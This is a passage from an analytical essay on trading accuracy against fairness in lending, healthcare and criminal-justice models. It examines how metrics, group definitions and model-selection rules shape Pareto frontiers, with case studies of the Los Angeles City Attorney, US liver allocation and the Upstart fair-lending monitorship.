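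ROSSI and WHAS each had fewer than 100 people in the test set, so chance may explain part of this. The study therefore repeated some of the experiments with five random splits of the data. The table gives the averages for WHAS. Inconsistency is the average difference between a person's predicted risk and the predictions for similar people, so a lower figure is fairer by this metric.

| Fairness penalty | Inconsistency | C-index (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
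|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.29 | 0.669 | 0.300 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.568 | 0.239 |
| Strong | 0.15 | 0.543 | 0.248 |

Under the C-index, all three settings are non-dominated and fairness appears to reduce accuracy substantially, since a random ranking would score about 0.5. Under the Brier score, both penalised settings dominate the one without a penalty. These figures are rough, with standard deviations across splits of up to 0.08 on both measures. But the choice of measure would matter to a hospital, which needs a good ranking to decide whom to treat first and accurate probabilities to tell patients their chances of survival.

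### The fairness metric

Most of the metrics described so far compare decisions or error rates. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, argue that people care about what a decision does to them, and that the same refusal can do more harm to someone with few alternatives. They give the decision maker and the people affected separate utility functions. A third party, the "social planner", judges how fairly the benefits are spread across groups. If $U_s$ is the average utility of people in group $s$, the planner can use either of two standards:

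$$\text{Egalitarian: minimise } \sum_{s,s'}|U_s-U_{s'}|,\qquad \text{Rawlsian: maximise } \min_s U_s.$$

The egalitarian standard penalises differences between groups. The Rawlsian standard, named after the philosopher John Rawls, looks only at the group that does worst.

The Rawlsian and egalitarian standards can produce different sets of non-dominated policies. Suppose one lending policy gives two groups average utilities of 6 and 4, a second gives both groups 3, and the lender earns more from the first. The first policy dominates the second under the Rawlsian standard, because the worse-off group gets 4 instead of 3 and the lender also gains. Neither policy dominates the other under the egalitarian standard, because the lender earns more from the first but the second removes the difference between the groups.

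Gupta and colleagues compared the standards on German Credit, a widely used set of loan records. They measured the lender's utility as expected profit, meaning interest earned minus losses from defaults. With separate rules for each group, the lender could keep about 98 per cent of its maximum utility under the Rawlsian standard. Removing all egalitarian unfairness reduced the lender's utility to less than 75 per cent of the maximum.

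They also drew a conventional frontier, using accuracy and the gap in true positive rates, and calculated the utilities its policies would produce. These policies covered only a small part of the range of utilities that a direct search could reach, and many of them were dominated in terms of utility. Some of this was inevitable, because if both searches cover the same policies, a search for the best utilities cannot do worse on utility than a search for something else. It is more informative that the conventional frontier contained so few of the useful options.

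Measuring utility also requires a judgment about how much a loan is worth to the borrower. Gupta and colleagues say that their numbers are not recommendations. When they assigned women a larger benefit from repaid loans, the general pattern stayed the same. This is reassuring about the shape of the frontier, but a bank would still need numbers it could defend before using the method to discard particular policies.

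### The people compared

An approval gap also depends on how the bank groups its applicants. Suppose two models, J and K, are equally accurate, and each row of this table covers the same number of applicants.

| Applicants | Approved by J (%) | Approved by K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 70 | 62 |
| Older men | 50 | 62 |
| Younger women | 50 | 58 |
| Older women | 70 | 58 |

J approves 60 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women, so its gap between the sexes is zero. K approves 62 per cent of men and 58 per cent of women, a gap of four points, so J dominates K. If the bank instead compares all four rows and takes the largest difference, J's gap is 20 points and K's is still four, so K dominates J. Comparing only the two age groups would also hide J's 20-point gap, because J approves 60 per cent of each.

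Metrics that compare similar individuals also require a value judgment, because developers have to decide who counts as similar. In *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, a person's score can change when the comparison group changes, even if the prediction stays the same. In one of the WHAS experiments, a quarter of the test patients had nobody similar enough for a comparison. The formula gave these patients a perfect score, although there was no evidence that the model had treated them consistently.

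### The models and data searched

Earlier sections showed that a frontier can move if the bank allows lotteries or uses group membership. How much this matters can depend on the fairness metric. Gupta and colleagues tested policies in which the chance of approval rises gradually with an applicant's score, instead of jumping from zero to one at a threshold. They measured what share of the area between a poor reference point and an ideal point each frontier dominates, so a higher share means better options.

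| German Credit, test data | Fixed thresholds | Gradual chances |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, one rule for everyone | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Egalitarian, separate rules | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Rawlsian, one rule for everyone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Rawlsian, separate rules | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Lotteries brought a large improvement only under the egalitarian standard with separate rules for each group. A bank that uses separate rules but refuses to decide loans by chance would lose many options under the egalitarian standard and none under the Rawlsian one. A bank that refuses to use group membership would lose options under both standards, but more under the egalitarian one. Either bank may have good reasons to refuse, since lotteries and separate rules can both give different answers to two applicants with the same financial record.

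Some researchers recommend collecting more data about the disadvantaged group, which can make predictions for that group more accurate and reduce the disparity. Cooper and Abrams object that data collection is often a form of surveillance, and that these groups already face more of it than others. A plot of accuracy against disparity shows the improvement but leaves out this burden, because neither axis measures it.

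One research group that Cooper and Abrams discuss assigned a burden to each piece of data, but assumed that it was the same for everybody. Cooper and Abrams reply that disclosing gender identity burdens transgender people more, because it exposes them to discrimination. They suggest treating surveillance as a constraint and asking how much of it would be tolerable in return for more fairness. The answer might be none, or a few well-chosen pieces of information.

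### Interventions nobody considered

All seven models either approve or refuse each applicant. The bank could also offer smaller loans to some of the applicants it now refuses, which might narrow the gap without exposing the bank to large losses. But this option could not appear in the table, because accuracy compares a yes-or-no prediction with a yes-or-no outcome and cannot score a third kind of decision.

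In criminal justice, the options missing from the frontier may matter more. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes the legal scholar Sandra Mayson's argument that a high risk score should lead to support instead of punishment. If support made released defendants less likely to reoffend, a court could release more people from both groups without causing more crime. A frontier calculated from past records cannot include this possibility, because the support would change the outcomes. The predictions would still have unequal error rates or be poorly calibrated for some group, but the paper suggests that these errors may be less troubling when the decision is meant to help.

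The period over which researchers count effects can also exclude options. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assumed that policymakers would want the rule with the greatest immediate benefit among those that meet their fairness requirement. Cooper and Abrams object that detention may make a later arrest more likely. If it does, a rule that detains fewer people could look worse in the first year but better over ten years. A court may therefore have better options even when the frontier is steep, although separate evidence would be needed to show that support programmes work or that detention increases crime.

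### How more criteria weaken dominance

The obvious response to these omissions is to add criteria. Suppose B needs 40 pieces of information about each applicant and E needs only 10. If the directors add the amount of data collected as a third criterion, B no longer dominates E, and E returns to the frontier.

This happens more often as the number of criteria grows. Suppose that developers score $n$ models at random on $d$ independent criteria, with no ties. Let $E(n,d)$ be the expected number of non-dominated models. With one criterion, only the best model is non-dominated, so $E(n,1)=1$. With more criteria, sort the models from best to worst on the first one. The model in position $k$ is worse on that criterion than the $k-1$ models above it and better than all those below, so only the ones above can dominate it. It is therefore non-dominated exactly when none of them beats it on all the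 other $d-1$ criteria. Since the scores are independent, each of the first $k$ models has the same chance of being non-dominated among them on those criteria, which is $E(k,d-1)/k$. Adding up these chances gives

$$E(n,d)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{E(k,d-1)}{k}.$$

With two criteria, this is $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n$. For 100 models, the formula gives the following results:

| Criteria | Expected number of non-dominated models |
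|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 27.9 |
| 5 | 43.9 |

With 11 criteria, the number in Kamani and colleagues' method when there are five racial groups, more than 95 of the 100 models would be non-dominated. These figures are only a guide, because real criteria are not independent. Fewer models will be non-dominated if those that do well on one criterion also tend to do well on the others, and more will be if the criteria conflict, as accuracy and fairness often do.

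Dropping a criterion usually makes the list shorter but gives that criterion no weight. If the directors look only at accuracy and the approval gap, they will discard E no matter how much less personal data it uses. The table would be the same whether they had decided that privacy did not matter or had never considered it.

The directors can also shorten the list by combining criteria or setting limits, but both involve value judgments too. The egalitarian formula adds up the differences between groups, which gives each pair of groups the same weight. A limit of 20 pieces of information per applicant would rule out B even if no other model matched its combination of accuracy and disparity, though a stated limit is at least easier to challenge than a criterion left out of the table.

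### Does a trade-off remain?

Cooper and Abrams identify four assumptions that research on the trade-off often leaves unstated:

- Accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed.
- Mathematical equality is an adequate model of fairness.
- Researchers can measure accuracy and fairness without considering history.
- Collecting more data about marginalised people is a reasonable way to soften the trade-off.

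The examples above support their doubts about the last three. On equality, they add the example of affirmative action, whose supporters believe identical treatment can be unfair when people start from unequal positions. A bank that agreed might not consider an approval gap of zero the fairest result, and would then need a different metric.

Their argument about the first assumption is weaker. They say that the language of optimisation puts fairness and accuracy in conflict from the start, and that phrases such as "the cost of fairness" imply that fairness is what needs justifying. The wording can have that effect, since one could equally talk about "the cost of accuracy". But the definition of a Pareto frontier does not assume a conflict; any conflict has to come from the models, the data and the measures. If one model is best on both criteria, the frontier contains only that model (or others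 with exactly the same scores). On FLCHAIN, for example, only one of the tested settings remained on the frontier under the Brier score.

Cooper and Abrams also argue that if accuracy depends on records of past unfairness, researchers are really trading fairness against unfairness. This is persuasive where biased labels cause the apparent loss of accuracy, as in the arrest example, but other losses may have different causes. For example, a bank that approves more loans to close a gap may lose money on some of them, even if its repayment records are correct.

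Cofone goes further and calls the general trade-off a myth. He argues that accuracy always depends on which outcome somebody chose to predict. He accepts that a trade-off can exist, but only if the fairness metric does not include accuracy, the outcome reliably measures what the decision maker wants to know, and the outcome is not biased.

The first condition is too strict, because equal true positive rates can conflict with accuracy when a model is imperfect. Cofone argues that they cannot, since they require a model to recognise qualified people equally well in every group, which is true of a perfect classifier. But suppose a bank's imperfect model approves 90 per cent of the reliable payers in one group and 60 per cent in the other, and each group's threshold is already the most accurate for that group. To equalise the rates, the bank would have to move at least one threshold, which could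 not reduce its total mistakes and would usually increase them. This fits the Broward County results, where equal detention rates among people who would not reoffend raised estimated crime. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* also reports a consistent result by Pleiss and colleagues, who showed that even when fairness metrics are compatible, meeting them in practice can mean worse predictions for one group and no improvement for any other.

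Correcting biased outcome records does not always remove the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. In the earlier example, the records show that 80 of every 100 applicants repay in the first group and 50 of every 100 in the second. If the true figure for the second group is also 80, a perfect classifier would have no approval gap, so fairness and accuracy would not conflict. If the true figure is 60, a perfect classifier would still have a gap of 20 percentage points, down from 30 in the records. Closing that gap would require error rates in the two groups that add up to at least 20 percentage points.

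Cofone also relies on research on "model multiplicity", which shows that many models can be about equally accurate and still treat groups differently. This is a good reason to keep searching for better models, because a bank's current model may be well short of the frontier. But the research doesn't cover what happens once the bank has found the frontier.

Cofone is right that there is no universal trade-off, and the choices in this section show how much any curve depends on its assumptions. But if the directors accept the repayment records, the two measures, the groups and the list of models, A is still more accurate than D but has a larger gap, and they can't tell from either critique which model to choose.

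If the directors are unsure about one of these assumptions, they can follow Cooper and Abrams' advice to vary it and see whether the conclusions change. They could redraw the frontier with costs instead of accuracy, or with four groups instead of two. If B dominates E every time, they can discard E with more confidence. If E returns to the frontier when they count costs, they need to decide how much a bad loan matters compared with a lost customer before they argue about the trade-off weight.

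## Can a rule pick the model without a value judgment?

If the bank's directors agree on the measures and the list of models but still can't choose between B and C, they could use a formula. Engineers have many formulas for balancing several goals, and most need only the models' scores. The table shows which model each of seven rules picks, and which it would pick if the developers had never trained A, the most accurate model.

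| Rule | Pick | Pick without A |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest to the ideal point, scaled | B | C |
| Nearest to the ideal point, in plain percentage points | C | C |
| Knee: farthest from the line between the ends of the frontier | B | C |
| Knee: sharpest bend in the scaled frontier | C | C |
| Knee: best at the most weights | D | B |
| Most accurate model with a gap of at most 5 points | C | C |
| Smallest gap within one point of the best accuracy | B | B |

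None of the rules picks A, yet leaving it out changes three of the seven results.

### The model nearest the ideal

In *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020) needed one model from each training run to compare their method with others. They chose the model nearest the ideal point, a rule they call LINMAP, and expected it not to favour any particular objective. For the bank, the ideal point is 86 per cent accuracy with a gap of 2 points.

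To measure a distance, the bank first has to put accuracy and disparity on a common scale. A usual way is to divide each shortfall by the range of scores on the frontier, here 6 points of accuracy and 16 points of gap:

$$d(f)=\sqrt{\left(\frac{86-\mathrm{Acc}(f)}{6}\right)^2+\left(\frac{\mathrm{Dis}(f)-2}{16}\right)^2}.$$

The rule picks B, which has a distance of 0.527, compared with 0.534 for C, 0.843 for G, and 1 for A and D. Without the scaling, it picks C, which has a distance of 4.2, compared with 8.1 for B.

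If we delete A, the best accuracy falls to 85 per cent and the ranges shrink to 5 and 8 points. C's distance is now 0.548 and B's is 1, so B drops from first place to joint last. This happens even though B and C are unchanged and the rule would not have picked A anyway. Economists usually expect a consistent chooser who picks B from five options to pick it again from any four of them that include B.

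A developer could exploit this weakness by adding a model that no director would deploy. For example, adding one with 86.1 per cent accuracy and a gap of 40 points turns B's narrow lead over C into a large one (0.277 against 0.514).

The scaling works much like a trade-off weight. Dividing by the ranges makes 6 points of accuracy equivalent to 16 points of gap, a weight of 0.375 points of accuracy per point of gap. Without A, 5 points of accuracy are equivalent to 8 points of gap, and the weight is 0.625. B and C tie at a weight of 0.4, with lower weights favoring B and higher ones favoring C, so deleting A changes which of the two the implied weight favors. The squares in the formula also make the weight vary along the curve. Narrowing the gap by one point is worth about 1.1 points of accuracy near B, but only 0.14 near C. The directors have not agreed to any of these figures.

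A small change in measured accuracy can also change the result. In a test set of 1,000 applicants, two more mistakes by B would lower its measured accuracy from 85 to 84.8 per cent, and the rule would pick C instead.

The original LINMAP did use people's preferences. Srinivasan and Shocker (1973), in *Linear Programming Techniques for Multidimensional Analysis of Preferences*, had people compare options in pairs and used the answers to estimate each person's ideal point and the weight they gave each attribute. In computational tests, the method recovered the true values on average, and it performed satisfactorily even when about 20 per cent of the comparisons were wrong. The bank could use it to estimate each director's weight. The shortcut of measuring the distance to the best available scores skips the comparisons, so it uses no evidence about what anybody prefers.

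Padh and colleagues used the shortcut to compare algorithms, and any reasonable rule is good enough for that if it treats the algorithms alike. A bank that used the shortcut to decide who gets loans would need to justify it on more than neutrality.

### The knee of the curve

*Finding knees in multi-objective optimization* (Branke, Deb and colleagues, 2004) argues that the most interesting models are those where a small improvement on one criterion would cause a large loss on another. It calls these "knees", after the shape of the curve. Choosing a knee is meant to help people who do not know their own preferences well. *A Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithm for Finding Knee Regions* (Yu, Jin and Olhofer, 2021) describes knees as the "naturally preferred" solutions in that situation.

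The argument works well against A, since few directors would widen the gap by eight points to gain one point of accuracy. *Non-Extreme Individual Minima for Improved Pareto Front Sampling Efficiency and Decision-Making* (Herrmann-Wicklmayr and Flaßkamp) argues generally for paying little attention to such steep or flat stretches at the ends of a frontier. The argument is less convincing against D, because a director with a weight above 1 would prefer D to C.

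Accuracy and disparity are different things, so we can call a gain in one "small" and a loss in the other "large" only if we already have some idea of how the two compare. Each formula for finding the knee includes its own way of comparing them.

*Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) uses one such formula, which picks the model farthest from a line between the two ends of the scaled frontier. For the bank, the line from A to D drops 6 points of accuracy over 16 points of gap, so the rule gives the same result as a weighted sum with a weight of 0.375 and picks B. Changing the units would not affect the ranking, but deleting A moves one end of the line, which raises the weight to 0.625 and makes the rule pick C.

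*Multi-Objective Recommendations* (2021) describes a simpler method that compares each model with its two neighbours and picks the one where the frontier bends most. The scaled frontier bends by about 33 degrees at C and 28 degrees at B, so this method picks C. But adding a new model close to either of them could change the angles, even if the new model were hardly any better.

A third method, included in *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023), tries many weights and picks the model that comes out best most often. If the weights on the two scaled criteria add up to 1 and every split is equally likely, D wins at 27.3 per cent of the splits, B at 26.6, A at 25 and C at 21.1. D is at the end of the frontier, so it is not a knee in the ordinary sense. The result also depends heavily on treating every split as equally likely, although the directors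 have already ruled out most of them.

These disagreements also occur with other data. *Pareto sensitivity, most-changing sub-fronts* (2025) notes that there is no widely accepted quantitative definition of a knee, and that most current methods can return a point that is merely somewhere in the middle of the front.

Some researchers therefore pick the knee by eye. *Systematic selection of surrogate models for nonequilibrium chemistry* (2026) did this to balance the error of chemistry simulations against their running time, because the curves differed in shape and automatic methods can be sensitive to noise. Picking by eye may be sensible when the people choosing are also the ones who will wait for the simulation. When a bank's developers choose a lending model, the choice affects applicants, so a rejected applicant has more reason to ask why the developers placed the knee at C.

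### A cap or a tolerance

The directors could instead choose one of the disparity limits that the developers used in their search and take the most accurate model that meets it. With a limit of 5 points, that model is C. Unlike the distance rules, a fixed limit leads to the same choice whether or not A is on the list, because removing a model that the rule did not pick cannot change which one it picks.

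However, with a cap of 5 points, the bank would reject a model with 90 per cent accuracy and a gap of 5.1 points. It would also not give up any accuracy to reduce the gap from 5 points to 3. The choice of cap matters a great deal too, since lowering it from 5 to 4 replaces C with G and reduces accuracy by two points. Padh and colleagues define a classifier as fair if its approval gap is no larger than a threshold $\tau$, because a gap of zero is usually unrealistic. That reason supports a threshold above zero but does not help anyone choose between 4 and 5.

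The bank can instead set a tolerance, which is the most accuracy it will give up relative to the most accurate model, and choose the model with the smallest gap within that limit. This resembles the test in US discrimination law of whether an alternative performs comparably. With a tolerance of one point, the bank chooses B, and with three points it chooses C. This rule puts accuracy first and uses fairness only to choose among models that are accurate enough.

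Which models fall within the tolerance also depends on the most accurate model. If the developers add one with 87 per cent accuracy and a gap of 30 points, only that model and A are within one point of the best, so the rule switches from B to A. Adding a model the bank does not want would therefore increase its gap by eight points. The bank can avoid this by setting a fixed minimum accuracy, say 85 per cent.

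*Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility* (2022) proposes a method that discards every point whose AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people, is below a tolerable level, then finds the remaining point nearest the origin. It is meant for comparing how well two models can trade one fairness definition against another. A developer who used it would have to decide what AUC is tolerable and how to weigh the fairness definitions when measuring distance.

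### The smallest error for the worst-off group

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, start from a moral principle. They treat each group's risk, meaning its average prediction loss, as a separate criterion, and choose the Pareto optimal classifier whose worst group risk is smallest:

$$h^*=\arg\min_{h\in \mathrm{PF}}\ \max_a\ r_a(h),$$

where $r_a(h)$ is the risk of classifier $h$ for group $a$.

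The bank cannot apply this rule to accuracy and the approval gap, because neither gives the error in each group. Suppose the two groups are the same size and have the following errors.

| Model | Error in group 0 (%) | Error in group 1 (%) | Worst group's error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 19 | 19 |
| B | 12 | 18 | 18 |
| C | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| D | 22 | 18 | 22 |
| E | 15 | 17 | 17 |
| F | 18 | 18 | 18 |
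| G | 20 | 18 | 20 |

The rule picks E, which the directors had discarded because B dominates it on accuracy and the approval gap. It rejects F, although F's errors are equal across the two groups, because E makes fewer errors for both. Martinez and colleagues would call F's extra errors "unnecessary harm".

The best argument for the rule is that people who disagree about how much equality is worth may still agree that a hospital should not diagnose one group less accurately if nobody gains. Martinez and colleagues show that, with two groups, the minimax classifier also has the smallest difference in risk of all the Pareto optimal classifiers. They leave policymakers to decide whether to go further and equalise the risks by making predictions worse for the better-off group.

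Minimax is still a demanding principle. Moving from B to E avoids one mistake per 100 people in group 1 and adds three per 100 in group 0. Someone could give extra weight to the worse-off group and still think that adding three mistakes to avoid one is too much. Under minimax, the move would be justified even if it added thirty, as long as group 1 remained worse off.

Martinez and colleagues tested the rule on clinical notes from intensive care patients, using a neural network to predict who would die. They divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

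| Method | Average over all patients | Worst group | Difference between best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| Sampling every group equally | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax, then equalised | 72.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

Minimax raised the worst group's accuracy by more than 50 points, but average accuracy fell by 13 points. Much of this effect probably has little to do with age or ethnicity. Ordinary training did badly on patients who died, and treating them as a group gives this rare outcome more weight. Equal sampling achieved most of the improvement. On the Adult income data, with groups defined by gender, a minimax neural network was 81.3 per cent accurate for men, the worse-off group, compared with 80.5 per cent for an ordinary logistic regression. Accuracy for women hardly changed.

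Minimax also ignores group size. The smallest group in the intensive care data made up 0.4 per cent of patients, and if it had the highest risk, the choice of model would depend on it. The directors would have to choose the groups and trust the recorded outcomes, which Martinez and colleagues assume are free of discrimination.

The training method makes these priorities visible by giving each group a weight. It trains a model to minimise the weighted sum of the group risks, shifts weight towards every group whose risk is at least as high as the lowest worst-group risk found so far, and trains again. A bank that accepted the principle could look at the final weights and ask whether it also accepted the priorities the principle required.

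### Stating the weights outright

Some economists would start with a welfare weight for each group. Gans (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, describes an approach that Rambachan and colleagues (2020) developed for allocating a limited number of places. The algorithm predicts each person's outcome as accurately as it can. The planner then multiplies each person's predicted benefit by their group's welfare weight $\phi_g$ and gives the places to those with the highest results.

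Suppose a diabetes programme has room for everyone whose weighted risk is at least 50 per cent. If one group has a weight of 1 and a disadvantaged group has a weight of 1.25, their thresholds for unweighted risk are 50 and 40 per cent. Anyone who objects to the lower threshold can see the weight that produced it and argue for a different weight.

Gans claims that this approach makes trade-offs explicit, while fairness constraints can hide value judgments inside an algorithm. He also reports Rambachan and colleagues' result that, under reasonable conditions, accurate predictions with suitable thresholds can do at least as well as any algorithm that meets the typical fairness constraints. His claim that the approach improves accuracy by 5 to 30 per cent in practice has much weaker support, because he does not cite the studies behind it. The theoretical result also assumes the planner may use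 a different threshold for each group, which the law may prohibit.

The bank's trade-off weight works similarly. If the directors agree on 0.3, they get B whether or not A is on the list. The line rule also picks B while A is on the list, but its weight of 0.375 depends on which models are at the ends of the frontier. A director can be asked to justify 0.3, but the fact that the developers trained A is not a sensible reason to use 0.375.

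The approach requires somebody to choose the weights, but Gans does not explain how a planner should make that difficult choice.

### Accepting only improvements on present practice

A bank might avoid weights by replacing its current model only with one that dominates it. It could then switch from E to B or from F to C, but if it uses A, it has to keep A, because every other model is less accurate. Every switch the rule allows is acceptable under any weighting, but the rule also blocks any switch that makes either criterion worse, so a bank with an 18-point gap keeps it. If the current model is worse than all seven on both criteria, any of them would be an improvement, and the rule doesn't determine which one to pick.

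Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, also take current practice as their baseline. They look for an algorithm that enough of the people involved will accept, rather than a perfectly fair one. They used records of 300,000 people arrested in a large metropolitan area to forecast whether each would be arrested again after release. To answer the criticism that algorithms favour white people, they trained one on white people only and applied it to everyone. They argue that the change would leave no group worse off and at least one better off, making it "a form of Pareto improvement".

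The results depend on what we compare them with.

| Training | White people forecast to be arrested for violence (%) | Black people forecast to be arrested for violence (%) | Violent re-arrests of Black people that the forecast missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's records | 12 | 12 | 74 |
| White people's records only | 9 | 16 | 72 |
| White people's records, with less weight on violent re-arrests | 3 | 5 | 91 |

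Compared with ordinary training, training on white people's records made forecasts of violence less common for white people and more common for Black people, so on this measure it was not a Pareto improvement. Berk and Elzarka could reply that their baseline is what magistrates do now, but their main comparison with current practice concerns accuracy. Forecasting no arrest for everyone would be wrong 43 per cent of the time, while the ordinary algorithm's forecasts of no arrest were wrong about 32 per cent of the time. This does not show how either group would fare compared with magistrates' decisions.

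The last version brought the groups closer together by treating violent re-arrests as less important, and it missed more of them. Berk and Elzarka acknowledge the harm to victims. In 2018 the city had 351 homicides, and 92 per cent of the victims were African American. Whether anyone is worse off therefore depends on whether we count future victims as well as the people arrested, and somebody has to decide that before applying the rule.

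### The case for using a rule anyway

A rule has advantages over an open discussion. Two teams with the same scores and the same rule will get the same model, and a bank that retrains every month doesn't have to repeat the discussion each time. If the directors commit to the rule before they see the results, they also find it harder to favour the model that suits them.

The timing matters because there are so many rules. A developer who has already seen the bank's table can justify B with a scaled distance, C with an angle, or D by counting weights, and each choice will seem to come from a neutral method.

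Choosing a model by an automatic rule still involves value judgments. A survey chapter by Branke classifies methods by the kind of preference information the decision maker provides, such as scaling, constraints and reference points. The automatic rules use the same information, so the developers set it by default if nobody chooses it deliberately.

Using a rule therefore still requires a value judgment about its scaling, its cap or its principle. For the bank, a cap of 5 points or a weight of 0.3 would be easier to defend than a distance, because an applicant can understand the number and the directors can give a reason for it. They would still need to give that reason, since the formula's result alone doesn't justify choosing C.

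## Who has chosen in practice, and what did they choose?

The bank and its seven models are invented, but a city prosecutor's office, the US transplant system and an online lender have had to weigh similar options in practice. The published account of the prosecutor's case ends before the office made its choice. At the lender, the two sides worked on the problem for more than three years without agreeing on how much accuracy loss was too much.

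### Options for the Los Angeles City Attorney

The Los Angeles City Attorney's Office set up a unit to offer social services to people who keep returning to court on misdemeanour charges. *Case Study* (2020), by Rodolfa and colleagues, explains that heavy caseloads and poorly linked records could prevent the office from considering a person's earlier cases at all. The unit had a limited number of places, so the researchers built models to predict who was most likely to return to court.

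Because the programme offers help, missing somebody is the mistake that matters most. Rodolfa, Saleiro and Ghani, in *Bias and Fairness*, contrast this with decisions such as whom to jail, where wrongly including somebody does more harm. The Los Angeles researchers therefore compared the groups' true positive rates and set a separate threshold for each group to bring the rates closer together.

The researchers discussed several options with the office's policy makers. With 150 places, precision was 72.7 per cent under one option and 70.7 per cent under another, a difference of three people (109 correct predictions compared with 106).

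Other options expanded the programme to 218 or 228 people. Extra places can make a fairness adjustment much easier to accept. Suppose a list of 150 reaches 20 per cent of the people in need in one group and 10 per cent in another. If the number of places is fixed, the office can equalise the rates only by dropping people from the first group. With more places, it can keep everyone in the first group and add people from further down the second group's ranking, but it needs funding for a programme about half as large again.

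*Case Study* reports that the office was implementing the system internally and exploring deployment, but not which option it chose. The project is therefore good evidence that researchers can present such options to officials, but it does not show what officials prefer.

Rodolfa and colleagues recommend that data scientists, decision makers and the people affected choose the fairness metric together. They expect it to be hard to agree in the abstract. In a bail decision, for example, one person may want equal numbers of mistakes in each group, while another wants everybody who should be released to have the same chance of bail. The researchers therefore suggest showing participants preliminary results from different metrics, so they can see how each would affect performance.

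This advice is sensible for people who have never had to quantify fairness. However, people who have seen the results can pick the metric that favours the model they already like. An office could reduce this risk by using one set of past cases to choose the metric and another to choose the model.

Even an agreed metric doesn't guarantee that the groups benefit equally. Rodolfa and colleagues describe a preventive treatment for diabetes that works better for people with a certain genetic background. Even if a model predicted risk equally well for everybody, the programme would widen the difference in health between groups. The same could happen in Los Angeles if the services suited one group better than another, so Rodolfa and colleagues suggest a trial that compares the deployed model with current practice.

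### Rules for sharing donated livers

Transplant policymakers have to decide how far donated livers should travel. Sharing livers over longer distances gives the sickest patients a better chance of getting a transplant wherever they live. But it also increases costs and the time the organ spends without a blood supply, which can damage it.

Wang describes how Bertsimas and colleagues studied this choice by using historical records from the US transplant registry to simulate hundreds of policies, all versions of seven basic schemes. For each policy, they recorded total deaths, how much access varied between regions, how far livers travelled, and how sick the recipients were. They then plotted the trade-offs and identified the policies that others dominated.

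One candidate policy ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Suppose one patient has an urgency score of 35 and is 400 miles from the donor hospital, while another has a score of 30 and is 50 miles away. If the penalty is one point per 50 miles, their scores become 27 and 29, and the nearer patient gets the offer. If it is one point per 100 miles, the scores are 31 and 29.5, and the sicker patient gets it. Once the penalty is fixed, a computer can rank the patients for every new organ without anyone reconsidering the trade-off. Wang therefore separates ranking patients, which is automatic, from choosing the ranking rule, which the researchers left to the policy community.

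In February 2020, the national transplant network replaced its regional boundaries with "acuity circles", which offer livers to the most urgent patients within set distances of the donor hospital. The network's board had approved the change in December 2018. The new system gives more weight to urgency and less to local boundaries, which is one way to settle the tradeoff the curves show. But the board's decision is weak evidence that a frontier influenced it, since its members could have chosen the same policy for other reasons.

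### A monitor for an online lender

The best-documented case concerns Upstart, a company whose machine learning models help banks and investors decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. The models use unusual information, including where applicants went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged people more if they had attended colleges that mainly serve Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this.

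In December 2020, Upstart agreed with the advocacy group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. The agreement authorised the monitor to test the model and publish recommendations, but Upstart kept the final decision.

Before the testing began, Upstart had stopped grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores and started grouping them by graduates' average income. It had also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80 per cent of students belonged to one racial group would, on average, be treated the same as other colleges.

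The monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close substitute for race. But it found that the model approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants, so the monitor began looking for a better model.

### The disparate impact test

The search followed a three-step legal test. US law recognises disparate impact when a practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it to. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022) sets out the steps for a lending model:

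1. Does the model have a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need?
3. If so, is there a less discriminatory alternative that would still serve that need?

In court, the lender has to establish the business need and the person suing has to show that an alternative exists, so a disparity alone is not a violation.

For the first step, the monitor used the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by another's. If the bank's model B approved 60 per cent of men and 50 per cent of women, its ratio would be 0.83. The monitor treated a ratio below 0.90 as large enough to matter if the difference was also statistically significant. This is stricter than the traditional threshold of 0.80 used as a rule of thumb in employment law. Only Upstart's ratio for Black applicants fell below 0.90. The ratios for women and Hispanic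 applicants showed some disadvantage but stayed above that threshold.

For the second step, the monitor assumed that Upstart had a legitimate need to predict default and early repayment, since both affect how much a loan earns. It did not test whether the model was necessary for that purpose.

The third step resembles a restricted search along a frontier. The laws that prohibit disparate impact also generally prohibit lenders from using race as an input to a credit model, so Upstart could not use the many frontier methods that require separate thresholds for Black and white applicants. The monitor instead tried many combinations of inputs and training settings, and measured each new model's error and disparities.

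It would reject an alternative that failed ordinary checks on model quality, created large new disparities for another group, significantly worsened existing large disparities, or predicted much less accurately for some group. These conditions shorten the list of models, but they also mean that a large gain for Black applicants could not justify certain losses for women or older people.

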